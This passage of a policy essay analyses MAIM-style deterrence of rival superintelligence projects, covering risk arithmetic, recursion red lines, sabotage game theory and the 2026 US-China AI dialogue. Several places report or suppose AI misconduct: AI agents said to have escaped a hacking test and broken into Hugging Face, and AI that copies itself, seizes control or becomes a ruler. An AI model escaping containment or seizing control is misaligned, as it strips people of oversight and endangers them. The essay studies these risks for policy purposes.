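In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Hendrycks and colleagues write that "if the rival state retains control and the AI is powerful, survival is threatened". The condition that the AI is powerful matters because B might keep control of a system too weak to dominate anyone. B might also share a powerful system with A, or lose control of a weak one. OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July 2026 and broke into another company, but nobody's survival was at stake. Mazarr expects a long series of dangerous incidents, some of them serious threats to the United States.

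A defender can fairly reply that superintelligence is neither modest nor easy to contain, but A has to make its threat before anyone knows whether the project will produce it. B may fail to control what it builds, which is what A fears, or it may fail to build it at all. If A bombs a project that was about to stall, it risks a war to prevent something that was not going to happen.

The distinction between keeping and losing control is also unclear. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it in practice have already lost it. A state under competitive pressure might hand so many decisions to AI that it dominated other countries without fully directing its own systems. Or it might control its AI for a year, subdue its rivals, and then lose control. In either case A would suffer both harms,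 so the dilemma understates the danger.

Some arithmetic shows how much A still needs to know. Suppose B does build superintelligence. Let p be the probability that B loses control, l the probability that this would destroy A, and k the probability that B would destroy or subjugate A if it kept control. The total danger to A is

pl + (1 − p)k.

If l and k are both 1, the total is 1 whatever p is, and the dilemma holds fully. Otherwise the total lies between l and k. Suppose, for illustration, that l is 90% and k is 30%. A then faces a danger of 36% if B has a 10% chance of losing control, and 60% if that chance is 50%. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons would protect A from domination might put k at 2%. If B's safeguards also keep p down to 1%, the total is only about 3%. So A can ignore p only if the two outcomes are about equally dangerous. If B has only a one-in-five chance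 of building superintelligence, A must also divide each of these totals by five.

### Do two doubtful complaints make a good one?

Lawyers often argue in the alternative. A tenant whose landlord sues him over a broken window may say that he never touched it and that it was cracked when he moved in. He loses nothing by offering both defences if either would be enough. A can likewise offer both justifications if B's hostile intent and the risk of an accident would each justify the threat on their own.

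The case is harder when neither complaint is sufficient alone. As a matter of prudence, the risks add up. In the example where the total is 36%, domination contributes 27 percentage points and loss of control 9. A's leaders would reasonably be more alarmed by the total than by either part. Combining the complaints could also make the threat more believable. Mowshowitz doubts that states would act in time, because they have rarely launched preventive strikes, and North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. A threat that appeals to both generals who fear domination and scientists who fear an accident would at least have wider support within A's government.

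The two justifications are harder to add together. The 27 points depend on what B's leaders would later choose to do with their power, whereas the 9 points don't depend on anyone choosing to harm A. If B has shown no wish to dominate anyone, the added risk of an accident does not make it an aggressor. It may still be reasonable for A to demand more from a rival that creates both dangers than from one that creates only one. For example, A might insist on inspections and be readier to delay a training run if B refused.

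A better defence of combining the complaints is that they are really one. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, and that an escaped AI might itself "become the hierarch". Either way, A would be subject to a power it could not resist. Someone who agrees with Pettit that subjection is an injury in itself could say that B wrongs A by creating such a power, whoever ends up holding it. The idea is attractive, but an escaped AI might kill people without ever ruling them. It also doesn't settle what B should do, since keeping A safe from an AI would take different precautions from keeping A safe from B.

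### Remedies that work against each other

Sharing a system eases the fear of monopoly but puts dangerous technology in more hands, as the example of giving model weights to twenty governments showed. Helping B with safety makes an accident less likely but domination more likely. Suppose A's researchers could give B a technique that cuts its chance of losing control from 50% to 10%. With l at 90% and k at 30%, the danger to A from an accident falls from 45% to 9%, but the danger from domination rises from 15% to 27%, because B is more likely to have a superintelligence that obeys it. The total falls from 60% to 36%, so A should share the technique.

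If A thought domination was the greater danger, it might reverse the two values, putting l at 30% and k at 90%. The same technique would then raise the total from 60% to 84%. These totals treat the two disasters as equally bad. On that assumption, A should help B with safety only if it fears an escaped superintelligence more than an obedient one. A government that considered extinction much worse than foreign rule would help B in many more cases. One that preferred extinction to rule by B might withhold research that could save everyone's lives.

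Mowshowitz makes a related point about the MAIM paper's proposals for controlling a recursion. He doubts they are sufficient, but says that if there were good answers, "that would be a case for moving forward" and not for MAIM. He is right about accidents, but A could still fear domination.

A limit on what the systems can do might address both fears. Patell and Guest discuss AI that lacks the ability to design superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. B could not directly use such a system to dominate anyone, and the system would do less damage if it escaped. But these abilities tend to emerge as AI becomes more generally capable, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Proposed mechanisms for enforcing limits through AI chips may need several years of development. An AI that is good at research could also invent something B could use for conquest, and a limit strict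 enough to prevent this might rule out much useful science.

A joint halt is more reliable. If neither state builds superintelligence, neither can dominate the other with it or lose control of it. A halt would also protect people inside the leading country, since Katzke and Futerman warn that even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate enough power to destroy liberal democracy there. But everyone would wait longer for any benefits superintelligence might bring, and some people would die of diseases it could have cured. A halt would also favor the state that is happier with the current balance of power, since, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, it would lock that balance in.

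Fear of domination alone may not make the two states halt, because it also gives each a reason to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study from RAND, extends a model of the race to include cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. Sabotage might not produce a halt either. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on the conditions for successful deterrence, describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Each side would still have been approaching superintelligence with a rival inside its networks, though the essay acknowledges that the sample of games was small.

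### The same words from a leader and a laggard

Suppose A tells B that a recursion could escape human control and kill everyone, and that A will disable any recursion B begins. If A is ahead in AI, its own laboratories are probably closer to a recursion than B's. A has some reason to fear that B will overtake it, but its warning about an accident applies at least as much to its own work. If A keeps racing, B will conclude that A wants to protect its lead. The Soviet Union drew much the same conclusion about Baruch's plan.

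Something similar happened among AI companies in March 2023, when Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced it in July. Musk had been warning about AI for years and may have been sincere, but it was easy to think that he wanted time to catch up. His motives affected how many people listened, though not how dangerous the systems were.

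Now suppose that A is behind and issues the same threat in the same words. A has good reason to fear an accident, and also to fear domination, since B may soon have A at its mercy. B will still suspect that A is exaggerating the risk of an accident to hold B back. If A mentions only the shared danger, it will be hiding its fear of domination, which is understandable but sounds more selfish.

Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", because an insincere government can make them as easily as a sincere one. Statements about shared danger have the same weakness. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is mainly worried about an accident. If a government trying to protect its lead would make the same statements, hearing them should leave B's estimate at 50%.

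A leader can give better evidence of its motive by stopping its own recursion. Suppose A, the leader, would stop with a probability of 60% if it feared an accident and 10% if it cared mainly about its lead. If B starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, seeing A stop should raise its estimate that A fears an accident from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%. A laggard's promise to refrain is much weaker evidence, because a laggard with no recursion to stop gives up very little. If a sincere laggard would make that promise with a probability of 90% and an insincere one with a probability of 80%, the promise raises B's estimate that the laggard is sincere only from 50% to about 53%.

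A laggard could show that it was worried about an accident by giving B its best safety research, which would make B's success more likely. It could also promise to withdraw its threat once B's project passed agreed tests. But a laggard that also feared domination might refuse to do either, and would not necessarily be lying about the accident. Whether it agreed or refused, its response could show which danger it feared more without showing that its other fear was false.

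The combined argument makes B more suspicious, because A can change its complaint whenever B answers it. If B proves that its system is safe, A can object to the monopoly. If B shares the system, A can object that it is no longer secure. B would therefore have little reason to make the first concession. A could reduce this problem by stating both complaints at the start, saying what would settle each, and promising not to invent a third. One threat can then rest on both justifications, although B has to satisfy two sets of demands that may conflict.

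### Intelligence recursion as a single red line

Hendrycks and Khoja have a simpler solution, and it is the best case for combining the two justifications. They describe an intelligence recursion as "the most plausible path to AI dominance" and also as a plausible path to losing control. A state could therefore make one demand, that nobody begin a recursion, without deciding which danger is greater. B would know what to avoid, and A could accept the same rule. The remedies would not conflict, because a recursion that never starts can neither give B a monopoly nor escape control.

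The two dangers go together largely because of the speed of AI progress. Suppose A is always six months behind B. If AI capability, measured on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, B's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as A's. If it doubles every three months, they are four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Faster progress also gives B's staff less time to check each new system before that system designs the next one.

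States have adopted a single ban for two reasons before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Some people supported the treaty because they feared radioactive fallout, and others because they hoped to slow the arms race. It greatly reduced the fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground for decades and the arms race continued. A ban on recursion might likewise reduce the shared hazard but not the threat of aggression, if B could find a safer way to the same position of power.

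The two justifications might conflict over a slow, supervised recursion. Suppose B's AI systems design each new model, but people test it for three months before letting it design a successor. Because people still supervise the work, this may not meet the definition of a recursion. If the testing is any good, the risk of an accident is much lower than at full speed. But if capability doubles with each generation, B's systems are still four times as capable as those of a rival six months behind. If A's red line covers this project, A is objecting mainly to B's lead and should say so. If A is mainly worried about an accident, it should leave the project alone as long as the testing remains serious.

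B could then shorten the tests a little at a time, from three months to ten weeks and then to eight. MIRI calls this "salami slicing". A could ask for a minimum testing period, but it would need inspectors to check that B complied. MIRI considers MAIM circular here, because the threat is supposed to get A access to B's laboratories, but A needs that access to know when to carry out the threat.

B could also become dominant without a recursion. Its engineers might spend ten years building specialised systems that could track all of A's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and then add a working missile shield, with people directing all of the research. According to MIRI, a red line is effective only if the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it, and a ban on recursion does not meet that condition here. Such a ban would not prevent every accident either, since the agents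 that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, not designing their successors.

Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that they claim only to have identified the most likely route to dominance, and that blocking it would be worthwhile even if others remained open. That seems right, since a ban on full-speed recursion can be a good rule without covering every danger. But A would need a separate argument for threatening the missile shield or the supervised laboratory.

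MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at advanced chips or large data centres. This would block more of the routes to both dangers and be easier to monitor, but it would delay some other benefits of advanced AI. Barnett and Scher also describe a regime of sabotage threats that keeps AI capabilities low, and they hope the threats alone would lead countries to police themselves. But the grounds for enforcing a limit by sabotage are weaker the earlier it is set, which is a problem for this regime as well as for the low limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

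## How do governments and analysts describe rival AI projects today?

The American and Chinese governments mostly describe each other's AI work as competition. Since September 2026 they have also described AI as a danger to both countries. In their main public statements since 2023, neither has called the other's AI project aggression, and no other government appears to have accused a rival of it. Officials might use harsher words in private, and a government planning sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet. Strategists such as Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for AI dominance can be an act of war, but so far states do not seem to have adopted that claim.

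### Washington wants to win

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it its top annual recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI that would match people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, pointed out that the commission gave little evidence that China was running such a project. The commission does not make policy, but its choice of model was not reassuring, because the original Manhattan Project produced a weapon that the United States used three weeks after testing it.

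President Trump made the same comparison on 24 November 2025, in his order launching the Genesis Mission. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but he wanted it to apply AI to science, not to build superintelligence. He told the Department of Energy to bring its supercomputers and scientific data together on one platform, train models on the data, and develop AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate research in fields including nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Chinese officials may find it hard to tell this effort from a superintelligence project, because the same department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and agents that speed up semiconductor research could also speed up AI development.

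Trump had used stronger language that July. In a statement at the front of *America's AI Action Plan*, he called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. But most of the plan concerns faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and wider use of AI by companies, government agencies and the armed forces. The United States could achieve all of that and still be unable to disarm China, so the word "dominance" is poor evidence that Washington is seeking a strategic monopoly.

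When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump sounded a little more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

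The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an American official who mentions superintelligence may mean a chatbot or a drone. When Trump told a summit that the United States led the world in superintelligence, he meant AI in general, not that an American laboratory had built superintelligence in the strict sense or was about to.

### Beijing objects to being shut out

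Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. In it, China says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The day before the announcement, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

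This is the closest Chinese officials come to the aggression argument in these texts. But they complain that the United States keeps the technology from them, not that it will use the technology to conquer them. They call for access to chips and a bigger role for the United Nations.

Chinese officials have also written about loss of control. The 2023 initiative requires that AI always remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework whose list of future risks includes AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. The framework gives guidance to developers and does not accuse anyone abroad.

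Scholars disagree about how hard China is pursuing the most advanced systems. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks at the question in four ways and finds some truth in each. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. According to a May 2026 report from the American bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable AI will bring "unassailable strategic advantage", while China is betting that widespread adoption, scale and AI built into physical systems will matter more. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this account, since it sets targets for how widely people and firms should be using AI devices and agents by 2027 and 2030.

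If these accounts are right, the United States is closer than China to making the kind of bid that MAIM is meant to deter. But they rely mainly on public evidence, which would not reveal a secret Chinese project. China's priorities could also change if a recursion began to look feasible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

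The United States already openly tries to slow China's AI by limiting chip sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this policy could provoke conflict and wreck progress towards a global system for AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened the limits again days before the November summit, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's strongest options included restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. Both governments therefore treated an actual attempt to hold back a rival's AI as a trade and security dispute, without talk of armed attack or self-defence.

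### One dialogue with two names

On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as part of a round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. By the time Xi's state visit ended the next day, the two governments had agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

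The White House called their new AI dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), instead announced "a dialogue on artificial intelligence". On 28 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. American officials described the November talks as the first under the new arrangement, while the Chinese called them the next round.

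The names probably reveal little about what each government fears, because the Americans use theirs loosely. The practical gaps in the agreement matter more. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, notes that the two sides gave no date for opening the incident channel. They also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each would have to share.

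In September Bessent said that future talks might cover autonomous agents that nobody could control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

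Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be broader than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the 2024 understanding in its official account of that meeting, but VOA reports that no written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the new one.

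udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. If the meeting went ahead, neither side seems to have published a detailed account of it by early December. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, named AI safety and nuclear non-proliferation as global problems on which the two countries should coordinate more closely. In the same speech, which udn's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」* describes, he repeated Beijing's four red lines. One of them is China's right to development. An American demand that China abandon an intelligence recursion would very likely run into it, however sincerely Washington talked about safety.

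### How far does the dialogue support the shared-hazard argument?

Bessent's reference to uncontrollable agents and Xi's call for human control both suggest a danger to either country, whoever built the system, and to that extent the two governments are using the language of shared hazard. But the shared-hazard argument is also meant to justify one state threatening another's project to make it stop, and neither government has said anything like that. They have announced no limit on research, no inspections and no penalties. The incident channel is closer to the duty to warn that the International Court of Justice recognised in the Corfu Channel case.

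Some of the agenda has little to do with either justification. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen endangers both countries, but he is not a rival state seeking dominance, and his AI may be doing exactly what he tells it to do. Human control over military decisions concerns how armies use AI, and a laboratory could lose control of a research system even if every army kept humans in charge of those decisions.

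The experts VOA interviewed expect the channel to be modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Both governments would first need to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

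Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In a crisis, the other government may first want to know which of the two has happened. If an American AI agent disabled a Chinese hospital, Beijing would respond very differently to a laboratory error than to an operation by American intelligence. The channel would let Washington explain the cause quickly, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

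McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would bring them closer to the common safety standard a state would need to threaten a project on safety grounds. But a rule about release might take effect too late for a recursion, which could escape control inside the laboratory before any release.

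### What AI companies say about their own work

Leaders of AI companies have been more open than governments about the danger of their own projects. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. They thought superintelligence would eventually need an international agency with inspection powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later that month Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

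Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November 2026. According to VOA, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He asked researchers to depart from the "default path", which is vaguer than asking them to stop. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went much further, saying she wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027.

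These warnings fit the shared-hazard argument better than most official statements do, because the people giving them say their own projects are dangerous too. Altman's limit on annual progress would have applied to OpenAI as well as to any Chinese company. A government that wanted to justify threatening a rival on safety grounds could quote American executives, and China could do so as easily as the United States.

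But company leaders also talk about winning. In a January 2025 essay defending limits on chip sales to China, Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to make better AI. He hoped that the United States and its allies would gain that advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a similar future, but Amodei, whose company is trying to build the systems, described it as an attractive possibility. He believes that democracies would use such a lead better than China would. A Chinese strategist who disagreed could take the extinction statement as evidence for the shared-hazard justification and the chip essay as evidence for the aggression justification.

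### What Stokes recommended and what he did not

The idea of attacking a rival's AI project has entered mainstream policy debate in Washington. CNAS (2025) noted in December that proposals already ranged from a Manhattan Project for AGI to military pre-emption to stop anyone from building it. Stokes's study came out on 27 August 2026, and he discussed its subject at an online event. News coverage of the event led with the suggestion that the United States should prepare for extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

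In the study, Stokes recommends a scenario exercise, not the bombing of data centres. Officials would explore when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. At the event he added that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Officials might well conclude from an exercise that the intelligence would never be good enough, or that a strike would start a war. Governments plan for many things they do not intend to do. Around 1930, for example, American officers drew up a plan for war with Britain that included invading Canada.

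Stokes more directly recommends one hostile step, which is for the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would narrow a Chinese lead, but it would also give a second country a system that might escape control, so the proposal makes much more sense as a response to Chinese advantage than to the risk of an accident. His proposed exercise likewise concerns stopping China rather than any country that develops AGI unsafely.

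Stokes thinks loss of control is one of five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, along with economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and the political effects that follow. He denies that AGI would automatically make either the United States or China dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. This weakens the aggression argument, since a state that gets AGI first might gain much less power than its rivals fear. Stokes treats intervention as an option within a long strategic rivalry, and his recommendations do not depend on calling China an aggressor. He also wants the United States to talk to China about AGI through diplomatic channels.

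Chinese officials may not draw these distinctions. Anyone in Beijing who saw only the headlines would have learned that a former White House official wanted Washington to prepare to attack Chinese data centres. American officials would presumably be alarmed if a prominent Chinese institute proposed an exercise on stopping an American AI project, and hearing that it was only an exercise might not reassure them much.

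### Sabotage without an accusation

Other analysts are more worried about the race than about either competitor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Writing in June, before the dialogue began, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Frelinger and Mueller think states could enter an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, so that expectation would be dangerous even if it were false.

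Root's RAND study shows how such a race could lead to sabotage even if neither state thought the other was an aggressor or feared an accident. He starts with a single round between the United States and China. Both economies grow most if the countries cooperate, but the result is mutual sabotage. In an invented example, each country gets 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if they sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging the other, getting 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages it.

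Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated rounds, and possible pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The effect of repetition is a little surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often reward each other's restraint.

A model like this can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not whether governments face those payoffs. If sabotage also reduced the saboteur's payoff by 2, perhaps through retaliation or lost trade, sabotaging alone would be worth 2 and mutual sabotage −1 to each side. Each country would then do better to leave the other alone, whatever the other did. Exercises with human players, such as those MIRI describes, can reveal moves that a modeller has not thought of. But the players know that nobody will really retaliate, so they may take risks that a president would not.

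The incident channel could make sabotage slightly less attractive. Suppose American hackers secretly corrupted a Chinese model, and Chinese officials thought the malfunction was an accident and used the channel to warn Washington. The Americans would have to admit the sabotage or lie about it through a channel that both countries had set up to prevent misunderstandings. If China later discovered the lie, it would have little reason to trust further messages from the Americans.
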